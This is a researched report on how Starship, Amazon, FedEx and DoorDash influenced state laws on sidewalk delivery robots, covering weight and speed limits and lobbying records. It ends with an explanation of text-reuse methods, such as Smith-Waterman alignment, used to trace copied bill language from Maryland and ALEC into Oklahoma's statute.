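Starship recruited legislators partly by showing them its robot. In 2016 Robin Vos, the speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, saw a demonstration at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Catania said in Richmond (2017), *Lawmakers Push Bill Authorizing Robot Deliveries*, that Vos's staff then asked the company about bringing robots to Wisconsin. This is the company's account of who approached whom, but Vos later named the bill as one of his caucus's main initiatives.

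In Virginia, the company made the first approach. Senator Bill DeSteph, who had sponsored an autonomous vehicle law the year before, said one of Starship's lobbyists contacted him. After some research, he told her, "I would love to make some legislation. This is cool," according to RVA Mag's *New VA law paves way for delivery robots* (2017). Delegate Ron Villanueva, who chaired the House transportation committee, sponsored the matching bill. He first reacted to the robot with "Oh, a cooler on wheels", but grew more interested when he heard what it could do for shoppers and delivery companies.

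Both men filed their bills on 10 January 2017. Later that month, Starship brought a robot to Richmond, the state capital, the same day a Senate committee approved one of the bills. The Senate passed DeSteph's version unanimously (Woodall, 2017, *Senate clears a path for robots to deliver in Virginia*), and the House passed it 97 to 0. It became law on 24 February, 45 days after he filed it, according to Plural. Amazon and the food delivery company Grubhub sent the governor letters of support, although neither would benefit as quickly as Starship, according to PYMNTS's *Virginia Leads The Nation In Legalizing Delivery Robots*.

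Starship announced the law's passage on 28 February in *Virginia Passes Pioneering State-Wide Legislation to Allow Personal Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017), a press release with quotations from both sponsors. The company wrote that the law "permits the use of Starship's Personal Delivery Devices". The act names no company and covers any robot that fits its definition, though few robots besides Starship's did in early 2017.

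It is unclear how much of the text Starship wrote. The technology news site Recode reported in *A robot-delivery startup helped write state laws that are locking out competition* (2017) that the company had helped write the Virginia and Idaho laws. The Associated Press said that Virginia's lawmakers "partnered" with it, and Retail Dive said that the two sponsors worked with it to gather input. Villanueva credited all interested stakeholders. These accounts are consistent with either a company draft that legislators edited or a bill that legislative staff wrote on the company's advice. They are less direct evidence of company drafting than the emails between Uber and a bill sponsor's staff in Florida. A Senate committee also replaced the filed bill with a substitute, and the governor recommended further amendments.

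### Virginia's limits and Starship's robot

The Virginia act applies to robots that weigh less than 50 pounds without cargo and go no faster than 10 miles per hour. They must have brakes, lights after dark, and a plate with the owner's contact details and a number for the individual robot. They must yield to pedestrians, and they may not carry hazardous materials or travel on a road except to cross it. An operator, who may be as young as 16, must be "actively controlling or monitoring" the robot.

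Retail Dive explained that the operator need not see the robot but must be able to take over if a problem occurs. The act is looser, because it accepts monitoring as an alternative to control. It also doesn't limit how many robots one person may watch. Starship planned to have 100 robots per operator, according to Fortune (2016). In 2019 Catania told Washington's legislators that Starship's employees were each watching up to seven at a time.

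Starship's own robot easily met the main limits. It weighed 35 pounds according to Richmond and 40 according to Recode, fairly close to the weight limit. Its top speed was 4 miles per hour, and the speed limit was two and a half times that.

Virginia may have taken the figures from Washington, D.C., which adopted limits of 50 pounds and 10 miles per hour in 2016, when it became the first American city to allow the robots. Starship was about to start a pilot there, so the District could in turn have based its limits on the company's robot.

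### Rivals over the weight limit

One competitor was Marble, a start-up founded in 2015. *Robots May Deliver Your Next Meal* (Vanian, 2017) reported that Marble began delivering takeout in San Francisco with the review site Yelp in April 2017. Marble's robot weighed more than 80 pounds, which exceeded the weight limits in Virginia, Idaho and the bill then pending in Wisconsin. Another robot, the Gita, came from the maker of Vespa scooters and followed its owner around carrying bags. It weighed 70 pounds, which was within Idaho's limit but over Virginia's.

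The limits matter to rivals because a robot above them falls outside the exception, so the older motor vehicle code still applies to it and may keep it off the sidewalk. Before the Virginia act, Starship and Marble would have faced the same uncertainty there. The act removed that uncertainty only for Starship, and a court or police officer could reasonably infer that the legislature had meant to exclude heavier robots. The act gives cities only the power to prohibit robots on designated sidewalks, which would not have helped Marble, although Recode reported that cities could change the weight limit.

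Matt Delaney, Marble's chief executive, said the limits were unreasonable. He said his robots were based on the shape of electric mobility scooters, which people already use on sidewalks. Allan Martinson, Starship's chief operating officer, replied that the company had not meant to keep competitors out. He said competitors were "still in stealth mode" when Starship began lobbying, and that Starship still did not know how their robots worked. The dates partly support him, since Marble started its public service only after Virginia and Idaho had enacted their laws.

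Martinson also said that the limits were "not random but based on safety estimates". Villanueva said the 50-pound limit came out of a discussion about what pedestrians would feel safe having next to them. When a robot hits somebody, its speed matters more than its weight, because its energy rises with the square of its speed. A 50-pound robot at Virginia's legal maximum of 10 miles per hour has almost four times the energy of an 80-pound robot moving at 4. A limit designed around injuries would probably have allowed heavier robots at lower speeds. In Wisconsin, a spokesperson for Senator Chris Kapenga, one of the bill's sponsors, told Recode that they had doubled the weight of Starship's robot to get 80 pounds.

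None of this shows that Starship chose the figures to hurt Marble. The weight limit was also a lower barrier than GM's SAVE Act, which reserved fleets for carmakers, because a rival could meet the limit by building a smaller robot. But a limit that legislators base on one company's product favors that company even if nobody intends it. The Manhattan Institute's *Legislators, Don't Thwart Robot Delivery* accepted the concern for pedestrians but argued that too low a limit could stifle competition.

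Starship's own robot was later too heavy for Virginia's law. The one it showed in Washington state in 2019 weighed about 60 pounds empty, which was over Virginia's limit at the time. Virginia raised the limit to 500 pounds in 2020, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### Idaho and Wisconsin

Idaho's bill, HB 204, lists only the House State Affairs Committee as its sponsor. *Idaho House Panel Approves Bill Allowing Personal Robots on Sidewalks*, a newspaper report that Government Technology republished in 2017, said the bill came "at the request of Starship Technologies". Catania spent much of the committee hearing answering questions about safety, and said the robots had met more than 3 million people without incident. The company also demonstrated a robot in the committee room. Representative Melissa Wintrow cast the committee's only vote against the bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's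 *Bill allowing robots to travel on Idaho sidewalks wins House committee approval*. Three members opposed it in the full House and none in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 24 March 2017.

The braking and monitoring rules in the Idaho Code (2017) match Virginia's almost word for word. Both states require brakes that "when active or engaged" bring the robot to "a controlled stop". The two texts almost certainly have a common source. It could be a Starship draft, or Idaho's drafters could have worked from the Virginia bill, which was public by January.

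Wisconsin's records are the most detailed, because the state makes lobbying clients report their hours and spending. The State of Wisconsin's *Starship Technologies* shows that the company authorized a single lobbyist, Nick Probst, on 26 January 2017. On 16 March it notified the state of its interest in a proposal on delivery robots that did not yet have a bill number. The bill appeared on 29 March, so Starship was lobbying on the subject at least 13 days before the text was public. The category it reported under covers "development, drafting or introduction", so the entry does not prove that it drafted anything. It spent $32,137 on 135 hours of work in the first half of the year, and nothing after that.

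Catania testified to a Senate committee on 18 April. The hearing took less than half an hour, and only he and the two lead sponsors spoke about the bill. Senator Duey Stroebel, the chairman, liked the concept but questioned whether the state needed a law. Kapenga answered that state law tends to get murkier as new technology emerges, and that he wanted any robot company to know where it stood. At the Assembly's hearing the next day, a representative of a Wisconsin test site for automated vehicles and two private individuals joined Catania in support. The Wisconsin State Assembly's *Record of Committee Proceedings* (2017) lists no opponents.

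The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 97 votes to none on 10 May, six weeks after it was introduced, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *History of Proposal* (2017). Governor Scott Walker signed it on 21 June. Farber (2017), in *This State Just Became the Third in the U.S*, repeated Recode's reporting that Starship had helped with the Wisconsin proposal and that its lobbyists had also worked on the Virginia and Idaho bills. StateScoop's *Sidewalk drones find new home in Wisconsin, the third state to legalize* reported that Starship was not yet operating in any of the three states.

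### The eight laws

| State | Date | Weight limit without cargo | Starship's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 24 February 2017 | 50 pounds | Approached the Senate sponsor; reportedly helped write the bill |
| Idaho | 24 March 2017 | 80 pounds | Requested the bill, reportedly helped write it, testified |
| Wisconsin | 21 June 2017 | 80 pounds | Lobbied before introduction, reportedly helped with the proposal, testified |
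| Florida | 2017 | 80 pounds in a House bill | No drafting documented |
| Ohio | 2017 or 2018 | Probably 80 to 120 pounds | No drafting documented |
| Utah | 2017 or 2018 | Probably 80 to 120 pounds | No drafting documented |
| Arizona | 2018 | Probably 80 to 120 pounds | No drafting documented |
| Washington | 30 April 2019 | 120 pounds in the bill as introduced | Testified and worked closely with legislators; no drafting documented |

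The order comes from a 2019 Starship Technologies press release. The "probable" limits are based on *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* (2020), a survey that found limits between 80 and 120 pounds in most states.

For the four states in the middle, the evidence of Starship's involvement is similar wording and the company's own general statements. Recode cited a Florida bill with a 50-pound limit as an example of the laws Starship was trying to pass. A House bill from the same session, the Florida Legislature's *CS/HB 601* (2017), allowed 80 pounds and repeated Virginia's four-part definition of the device nearly verbatim. Arizona's bill matched Idaho's braking and monitoring requirements and added $100,000 of liability insurance. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *HB 2422*, names Representative Townsend as the prime sponsor and does not mention any company.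 By then legislators could have copied the text from earlier states without Starship's help. Starship said in its press release that it "often works with states" on these rules, but this is weak evidence that it had a role in Ohio or Utah.

According to the same release, Starship "played a key role in this bill" in Washington, and GeekWire likewise reported that the company worked closely with lawmakers. On 28 January 2019 Starship drove a robot around the Capitol campus at lunchtime, and Catania then testified to the transportation committees of both chambers. Senator Marko Liias and Representative Shelley Kloba, both Democrats, had introduced identical bills, so the idea now had sponsors from both parties. Five days before the demonstration, Amazon had put half a dozen of its own robots on the streets of Snohomish County.

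Nobody testified against the Washington bill. The legislature reduced its maximum speed from 10 miles per hour to 6, which was still faster than Starship's robot could go. The bill passed the House 92 to 2 and the Senate 46 to 0, and a Starship robot carried it to Governor Jay Inslee for the signing.

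## How the robot template was rewritten for Amazon, FedEx and DoorDash

The weight limits that suited Starship's robot in 2017 were too low for the robots Amazon and FedEx introduced two years later. In January 2019, Amazon launched Scout, an electric cooler on six wheels that a van dropped off in a neighborhood to carry packages to front doors. Scout weighed about 100 pounds and moved at about 3 miles per hour, according to Sunflower State Journal's *Automated delivery legislation in doubt*. A month later, FedEx unveiled Roxo, which stood more than four feet tall and weighed about 450 pounds. DEKA, the company that invented the Segway, built Roxo on the base of an electric wheelchair that can climb steps.

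Virginia's 50-pound limit excluded both Amazon's Scout and FedEx's Roxo. Washington state's bill allowed 120 pounds, which was enough for Scout but not for Roxo. Starship's first robots carried 22 pounds within two or three miles. FedEx wanted Roxo to carry 100 pounds up to five miles, partly along the edges of roads, but the 2017 laws mostly kept robots on sidewalks.

### Bills in more than a dozen states

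Wired reported in *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* (2020), reposted by the Teamsters union, that the two companies had "seeded and backed" similar bills in more than a dozen states that year, and that at least six had become law by late August. "Seeded" could mean anything from suggesting a bill to supplying a finished draft. The article gives specifics about drafting only for Kansas, where lawmakers and lobbyists said Amazon had helped write a bill that failed. Amazon did not answer Wired's questions about its role but said it broadly supported the legislation. FedEx said it was seeking authority to operate Roxo across the country.

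Some of these bills revised states' earlier robot rules. Idaho's bill set a weight limit of 200 pounds, up from 80 in the law Starship had requested three years earlier. Utah's had no weight limit, and legislators called it "the R2D2 bill" after FedEx brought its robot to the statehouse.

Amazon and FedEx wanted different laws, as their responses to a Maryland bill show. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 874* (2020) allowed robots of up to 200 pounds and limited them to 3.5 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks. Amazon's Scout weighed half the limit and traveled just under that speed. FedEx's Roxo weighed more than twice the limit and had a top speed of 10 miles per hour, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Amazon registered in favor of the bill. FedEx registered in favor only with amendments, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*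 (2020), and also filed amendments to the House version. No public document names the author of the bill, but the bill was almost certainly written with Scout in mind.

In 2021 FedEx's lobbyist told Kansas senators that without a higher weight limit "we could not operate here" (Oneto (2021), in *Support for SB 161, with requested amendments*). In New Hampshire, supporters of one bill proposed an amendment with a class for each product. According to Government Technology, it would have let devices like Roxo travel at up to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks and 20 on roadways. It would have classed robots of up to 80 pounds that follow their owners as "mobile carriers" and restricted them to sidewalks and crosswalks.

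### Virginia goes from 50 pounds to 500

Amazon's role in Virginia's 2020 revision is better documented than Starship's in the original act. Retail Dive reported that Senator Dave Marsden, the Democrat who introduced SB 758, told the Senate transportation committee that the bill was "brought to us by our friends ...". Amazon was then building its second headquarters in Arlington and had pledged $20 million for affordable housing nearby. Retail Dive saw the bill as a sign that the company meant to use its new position in the state.

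As filed, the bill raised the weight limit from 50 to 200 pounds and ended local governments' power to regulate or prohibit the robots. VACo, the state's association of counties, negotiated with Marsden and the bill's supporters to get some of that power back, as it explained in *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*. The Senate committee approved the negotiated version 15 to 0. By the time the House of Delegates voted in February, the weight limit had risen to 500 pounds.

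It is unclear from these accounts who asked for the second increase. FedEx is the most likely source, because Roxo was too heavy for the 200-pound limit and FedEx was backing that year's bills alongside Amazon. Scout weighed only half the limit.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020) became law in April. It changed the weight limit and several other rules that had suited Starship's sidewalk robot.

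- Where no sidewalk is available, a robot may use the side of a road with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less. Local governments may add safety requirements there but may not ban it.
- The robot need not be electric.
- The 2017 rule that an operator must be "actively controlling or monitoring" the robot is gone, although the act still defines the operator as whoever controls or monitors it.
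- The robot may carry hazardous materials if it complies with federal law on transporting them. The 2017 act had forbidden them altogether.

The sidewalk speed limit stayed at 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a robot at the new weight limit has ten times the kinetic energy of one at the old limit. FedEx argued that Roxo weighed about the same as a modern electric wheelchair, which people already use on sidewalks. The weight comparison is fair, but a wheelchair carries a person who can see who is ahead.

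### Pennsylvania's 550 pounds

Pennsylvania went further that autumn. Senator Ryan Aument's SB 1199 became Act 106 on 1 November 2020 without Governor Tom Wolf's signature, according to Yeadon Borough's *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways*, and took effect on 30 January 2021. The act classes the robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds empty and travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on shoulders and roadways.

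The act also limits a robot's size to 32 inches wide, 42 long and 72 high, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. FedEx told the Maryland committee that Roxo was 29 inches wide, 39 long and 51.5 high, so it would have fitted with three inches to spare in width and length. There is no evidence of who drafted Act 106, and a legislator worried about blocked sidewalks would have wanted a width limit anyway. But Roxo was by far the heaviest of the well-known sidewalk robots, and the act's 550-pound limit is hard to explain without it.

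The speed limits were higher than Roxo's top speed, just as Virginia's 2017 limit had been higher than the top speed of Starship's robot. They left room for a faster model, so they did not simply describe the current one.

Nico Larco, who directs the Urbanism Next Center at the University of Oregon, said in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians* that many legislators had not had time to consider the ramifications. He asked who would be liable when a robot fell over or broke down.

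Few states allowed a robot as heavy as FedEx's Roxo in 2020. The survey *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* found limits of 500 pounds or more only in Virginia, Pennsylvania and North Carolina. Amazon's lighter robot could more easily meet the limits in other states.

### Why the companies moved early

Amazon and FedEx both said the robots would cut traffic and emissions. FedEx suggested in its written material for the Maryland hearing that a small robot could deliver a pizza in place of a full-size vehicle. In *Testimony from Amazon in Support of Senate Bill 874* (2020), Amazon's Jennie Massey called suburban sidewalks some of the least used infrastructure in certain regions and said Scout was helping the company reduce greenhouse gases. The traffic claim was doubtful for Scout, because a van still had to bring the robots to the neighborhood. The van might have made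 fewer stops, but neither company gave the committee any figures.

FedEx said Roxo would carry pizzas, groceries and auto parts, which its own drivers did not normally deliver, and would create work for technicians and remote operators. That addresses the concern about FedEx's drivers, but not about the people who already delivered those goods. Massey's testimony began with Amazon's $3 billion of investment in Maryland and its 7,000 full-time employees there. Those figures show Amazon's importance to the state's economy, but have no bearing on whether robots should be allowed on sidewalks.

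Legal certainty was the better argument. In 2019 New York City's transportation officials had sent FedEx a cease-and-desist letter warning that its robots violated several traffic rules. After a letter like that, a company has good reason to want a statute before it spends more money.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who drafted a model statute for automated driving, accepted that companies want certainty. But he told Wired that well-positioned companies with capable lobbyists had also recognized that this was the time to shape favorable legislation, "before everyone starts talking about it". The early state of the robots supports him, since neither Amazon nor FedEx was about to need permission in a dozen states. In the summer of 2020 Amazon was testing a small number of Scouts, on weekdays, in daylight, with an employee present. FedEx told Maryland's legislators that Roxo was a prototype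 and that it had not yet settled how customers would place an order.

The two explanations are compatible. Certainty is most useful to a company before it has built its fleet, which is also when cities, unions and disability groups have the least experience with the machines to base their arguments on.

### The robots went and the laws stayed

Amazon ended Scout's field tests in October 2022. About 400 people had been working on the project, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Abandons Autonomous Home-Delivery Robot in Latest Cut* (2022). A spokeswoman said that parts of the program "weren't meeting customers' needs". The same week, FedEx told employees it was ending Roxo because the robot did not provide enough value in the near term (Contreras, 2022, *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service*). Neither company blamed regulation, and both had obtained much of the law they asked for.

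The statutes stayed in force after the products ended. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* still had the 2020 wording on sidewalks and roadsides in July 2026, and Pennsylvania still takes applications under Act 106. Other companies could use both laws. Starship, whose own robot had outgrown the 2017 limit, was probably the first to benefit in Virginia.

Raising the weight limit therefore helped competition, unlike GM's attempt to reserve driverless fleets for carmakers. The result was worse for cities. Those in Virginia had lost the power to ban heavy robots from certain roadsides, and the two companies most interested in running them there had stopped doing so.

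### DoorDash asks for the road

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals and groceries, designed its robot, Dot, for trips of three to five miles. Dot weighs 350 pounds, carries up to 30 pounds and travels at up to 20 miles per hour. The company compares its behavior to that of a cautious cyclist. The weight limits written for FedEx's Roxo were already high enough for Dot, but DoorDash needed permission for it to use bike lanes and the edges of faster roads, and most earlier robot laws dealt with sidewalks.

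In August 2026 DoorDash showed Kentucky legislators a slide deck titled *Building the Future of Autonomous Delivery*. One slide claims that DoorDash "passed legislation" for Dot that year in Tennessee, Louisiana and North Carolina. DoorDash was crediting itself with passing the laws, which shows how it saw its role in the campaign but not who wrote the bills. There is independent evidence of the laws in Louisiana and Tennessee, but the only evidence for North Carolina is DoorDash's claim.

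Louisiana already had a robot law, with wording close to Pennsylvania's. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026), by Representative Bourriaque, changed it in ways that suit Dot. Robots had been allowed on the edges of roads with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, and the bill raised this to 55. It gave them the rights and duties of a "pedestrian or bicyclist". It removed the requirement to display lights at night and replaced local governments' power to prohibit the robots with a power to regulate them. The governor signed it on 29 May.

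The safety consequences are more serious than those of the weight limits. Drivers going 55 miles per hour have to notice and pass a small robot going 20, and after dark it may now be unlit. The reference to bicyclists' duties may bring back a requirement for lights, since cyclists have lighting rules, but the old text was clearer.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026), or HB 741, would have created a new law rather than amended an existing one. It would have allowed robots of up to 500 pounds on sidewalks, bike lanes, shoulders and the sides of roads, with speed limits of 10 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 20 elsewhere. It would also have required lights at night and barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on the robots or the companies operating them. The bill went to the House transportation committee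 on 4 March and got no further that session.

| Bill | Weight limit without cargo | Speed limit on sidewalks | Speed limit at the roadside | Robot of the period closest to the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 pounds | 10 mph | Crossing only | Starship: 35 to 40 pounds, 4 mph |
| Maryland SB 874, 2020 | 200 pounds | 3.5 mph | None stated | Scout: about 100 pounds, 3 mph |
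| Virginia SB 758 as filed, 2020 | 200 pounds | 10 mph | Unclear | Scout |
| Virginia SB 758 as enacted, 2020 | 500 pounds | 10 mph | None stated; roads up to 25 mph | Roxo: about 450 pounds, 10 mph |
| Pennsylvania Act 106, 2020 | 550 pounds | 12 mph | 25 mph | Roxo |
| Louisiana HB 606, 2026 | Under 500 pounds | Not changed by the bill | 20 mph; roads up to 55 mph | Dot: 350 pounds, 20 mph |
| Kentucky HB 741, 2026 | 500 pounds | 10 mph | 20 mph | Dot |

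Kentucky's bill required $100,000 of liability cover, the same as Arizona's 2018 bill, which dealt with much lighter robots. Representative Anne Gay Donworth urged a higher figure when DoorDash's Jake Holmgreen appeared before a joint transportation committee on 4 August, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Minutes of the 2nd Meeting of the 2026 Interim* (2026). Holmgreen said the company's autonomous machines had covered about 200,000 miles without a major safety incident or injury. That is few miles for judging the risk of serious accidents, which are rare per mile even for human drivers. He was unsure how many people monitored the machines but said someone always did. Senator Gary Clemons was worried about jobs.

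Holmgreen told the committee that DoorDash had supported HB 741. The operating rules in his slides match the bill on weight, both speed limits and insurance, but they leave out its ban on local taxes, fees and requirements. He promised "deep partnership with cities" on another slide.

DoorDash was more open about local rules in New Mexico, where it asked an interim legislative committee in July for a law that the state might take up in January 2027. The company wanted a 500-pound weight limit, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour near pedestrians, compulsory insurance, and a ban on extra local taxes, fees or rules except in the interest of public safety. KANW's *Delivery company DoorDash wants to roll out robots on New Mexico roads* reported that the company's presenters conceded they did not technically need a state law to deploy the robots. They said they wanted legislators to understand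 and approve of the technology first.

This concession weakens the argument from legal certainty that Starship made in 2017 and FedEx could make after New York's letter. If Dot may already operate in New Mexico, a statute would still protect DoorDash against a police officer or judge who disagreed, but it would most clearly change what local governments can charge and require. Senator Linda Trujillo, a Santa Fe Democrat, called that part a "huge red flag" and predicted that groups like the state's municipal league would fight it. Kierra Phifer, who heads DoorDash's public policy work in the West, replied that the company did not mean to "sidestep" local governments and wanted the authority to start conversations with them. A city would have little to bargain with in those conversations if it could no longer set fees and could impose only rules it could defend as safety measures.

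## How copied text is detected and measured

Emails, lobbying reports and legislators' accounts show who wrote some of the vehicle and robot bills. For others, such as Ohio's and Utah's robot laws, the wording is almost the only evidence. Political scientists and journalists therefore use computers to look for text reuse, wording that two bills share. A long enough match can show that two bills have a common origin, but it seldom shows who gave the text to whom.

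### Finding pairs worth comparing

State legislators introduce at least 45,000 bills a year, which makes about a billion possible pairs. Carefully comparing two 5,000-word bills takes about 25 million small calculations, so researchers run a quick search first and carefully compare only the pairs it finds.

Researchers remove line numbers and punctuation, convert capital letters to lowercase, and split each bill into a list of words. A program then records every run of, for example, five consecutive words, so a 27-word sentence yields 23 overlapping phrases. An index lists which bills contain each phrase, and two bills that share enough phrases become a candidate pair. *FindMyText* (2026), a paper on tracing passages in very large collections of web text, describes a faster variant by Kasprzak and Brandejs (2010). They indexed a short code computed from each chunk of text, then looked for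 places where several matching chunks lay close together.

Five matching words in a row may be a stock expression. A ten-word match is unlikely to occur by accident, but changing a single word breaks it.

### Scoring the best match

For the careful comparison, most studies use an algorithm that Smith and Waterman published in 1981. Biologists use it to compare DNA sequences, as *Optimal Detection of Sequence Similarity by Local Alignment* describes, and it works the same way on words. It is a "local" method, meaning it finds the stretch where two texts match best and ignores the rest. This suits legislation, because a copied clause may fill only half a page of a long transportation bill.

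The program draws a grid with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other across the top. Each cell holds the best score of any matching stretch that ends at those two words:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

Here aᵢ is word i of the first text and bⱼ is word j of the second. The term s is +2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The last two options skip a word in one of the texts and subtract 1 point. The zero lets a new match start anywhere, so pages of unrelated text cannot lower the score of a copied clause.

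The first sentence of the preemption section in ALEC's 2018 act, which ALEC publishes in full, has 27 words. It reserves to the state the power to regulate vehicles equipped with driving automation. The matching sentence in Oklahoma's statute, 47 O.S. 1702, has 28 words in the text that LegalFix's *State law preempts county or municipality authority* (2019) reproduces. The full grid has 756 cells. Its top left corner looks like this, with ALEC's words down the side and Oklahoma's across the top:

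| | Only | the | State | of | Oklahoma | may | enact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **the** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **State** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **may** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **enact** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The first three words match, for 6 points. Oklahoma's drafters then added "of Oklahoma", and skipping those two words lowers the score to 4. The next 22 words, from "may" through "driving automation systems in", all match, adding 44 points for a total of 48. ALEC's sentence then ends with "the State" and Oklahoma's with the name of the state. Continuing would lower the score, so the program takes 48 as the maximum and traces the path back through the grid to recover the matching words. A perfect copy of ALEC's sentence would have scored 54.

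Researchers choose the penalties, and their choice affects what the program finds. *Contradiction Detection for Rumorous Claims* (2016), a study of tweets, gave 1 point for each match and reset the score to zero at any difference, which finds only unbroken runs of matching words. That rule would split Oklahoma's sentence into runs of 3 and 22 words. The copying would still be obvious, but if someone had changed every sixth word, the rule would find only five-word runs.

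### Discounting boilerplate

A high score can also come from words that every drafter uses. Two robot bills, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 969* and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 433* (2021), both contain the ten-word formula "Be it enacted by the Legislature of the State of". The match scores 20 points but is not evidence of copying, because legislatures have used such formulas for generations. Shared definitions can mislead in the same way when bills take them from a common reference, as some self-driving bills do with the engineering document J3016.

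One common remedy is to give rare phrases more weight. A phrase that appears in n of N bills gets a weight of log(N/n). In a collection of 45,000 bills, a phrase that occurs in 20,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.35 (in base 10), while one that occurs in five gets about 3.95. Researchers can also delete the common phrases before comparing the bills.

Some judgments about copied text still require a human reader. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used text reuse to follow language from failed bills into the few that Congress enacts. According to *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), they sorted pairs of sections by hand into categories ranging from a clear match of policy ideas, through pairs on the same topic with different ideas, to "Boilerplate" and "Junk".

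### From Maryland to ALEC to Oklahoma

Oklahoma's statute matches ALEC's act in ways that boilerplate cannot explain. The two clauses after the first sentence, which override local authority and cancel existing ordinances, are identical for 64 words in a row, ignoring punctuation and numbering. Oklahoma also kept ALEC's title and put its own name in front.

The model act came before the Oklahoma bill. ALEC's members introduced the act on 10 August 2018 and finalized it on 18 September, according to ALEC Exposed, a website that archives the group's model bills. Senator Micheal Bergstrom introduced SB 365 in Oklahoma on 4 February 2019. Open States' *SB 365* (2019) records that the Senate passed it 29 to 12 on 5 March and the House passed an amended version 84 to 3 on 24 April. The Senate accepted that version 36 to 8 on 1 May, a count that the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Bill 365* (2019) confirms,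 and the governor signed it on 7 May.

How the text reached Oklahoma is less clear. Representative Ryan Martinez, the House sponsor, said that an informal group had formed in 2018 with lawmakers, transportation and public safety officials, local government leaders and companies such as Uber and Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Lawmakers Send Autonomous Vehicle Safety Bill to Governor* (2019) reports that the group thought the state's central location and many roads made it ideal for developing the technology. The article does not mention ALEC, and neither does the Oklahoma Senate's press release *Bill to regulate self-driving vehicles signed into law*, in which Bergstrom calls the measure "my bill". The wording would be the same whether a company in the group proposed ALEC's text, a legislator who belonged to ALEC proposed it, or a staff member found it on ALEC's website.

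Bergstrom wanted the bill for his own reason, which was to avoid "a hodgepodge of rules from city to city and county to county". A sponsor who copies a text may still believe in it.

ALEC's text was not entirely original either. In May 2015, more than three years before ALEC's act, Maryland's governor approved a drone law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Research, Development, Regulation, and Privacy Act of 2015* (2015). Its preemption section has the same three parts as ALEC's, in the same order. The first sentences of the two sections begin with the same 13 words, "Only the State may enact a law or take any other action to", and score 31 under the rules above. The clauses that cancel local ordinances share a run of 21 words.

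A small inconsistency in ALEC's act also points to an earlier source. The act refers only to "operation" when it reserves power to the state and overrides local authority, but to "testing or operation" when it cancels existing ordinances. Maryland's section uses "testing or operation" throughout, so "testing" in ALEC's act looks like a leftover from a text like Maryland's. Oklahoma's statute has the word in the same place as ALEC's act.

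None of this proves that ALEC's drafters worked from the Maryland law. They could have copied another state's drone law that was based on Maryland's, or both texts could come from an older source. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2015) names Senator Rosapepe, a Democrat, as the lead sponsor, which makes a conservative source less likely but doesn't rule out an industry one. ALEC does acknowledge using state laws on a closely related subject. It says in *An Act Relating to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, its model drone bill, that it based the bill on provisions of state laws.

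Comparing only one sentence can miss copied text. In the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 218*, from the 2019 session, the opening sentence states that the legislature "occupies and preempts the entire field". It scores only 26 against ALEC's, lower than Maryland's drone law, which is about a different machine. But the next sentence shares a run of 27 words with ALEC's act, including the unusual phrase "on the basis of those vehicles being equipped with". Somebody rewrote the beginning of a copied section, probably to match Missouri's usual wording for such clauses.

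### The Texas family of robot definitions

The robot bills are harder to trace because there is no company draft to compare them with, only other states' bills. They fall into two families with different wording.

The older family includes the laws that Starship supported in 2017. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2017 Wisconsin Act 13* defines the robot as an electronically powered device, intended primarily to transport property on sidewalks and crosswalks, that can operate "with and without the active control or monitoring by an individual". Missouri legislators were still using this pattern in 2021. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Substitute for Senate Bill No. 176* contains the 12-word phrase "with or without the active control or monitoring of a natural person", which also appears in Arizona's definition from before 2020.

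The newer wording appears in Texas SB 969, introduced in 2019 by Senator Kelly Hancock, who also sponsored the state's 2017 self-driving vehicle law. It drops the reference to operating without a human and describes a device "equipped with automated driving technology" that works with "the remote support and supervision of a human". The whole passage is 25 words long. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 and the House 134 to 7.

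The Texas bill, as Hancock filed it, limited the robots to 110 pounds, which would have allowed Amazon's Scout but not FedEx's much heavier Roxo. The enacted version has no weight limit. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2019) for the Senate committee hearing on 3 April shows Amazon, FedEx, TechNet, the Houston mayor's office and the maker of the Gita robot in favor of the bill, and Starship as "on" it, meaning it took no side. The list doesn't identify who wrote the bill.

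In 2020 Arizona's legislature replaced its older definition of a delivery robot with one very close to Texas's. The text of SB 1305 prints the two side by side, so a reader can see that wording from one family of bills replaced wording from the other, and that the old limits of 200 pounds and 7 miles per hour were removed. Bills in three more states resemble the Texas law, though each copies a different part of it.

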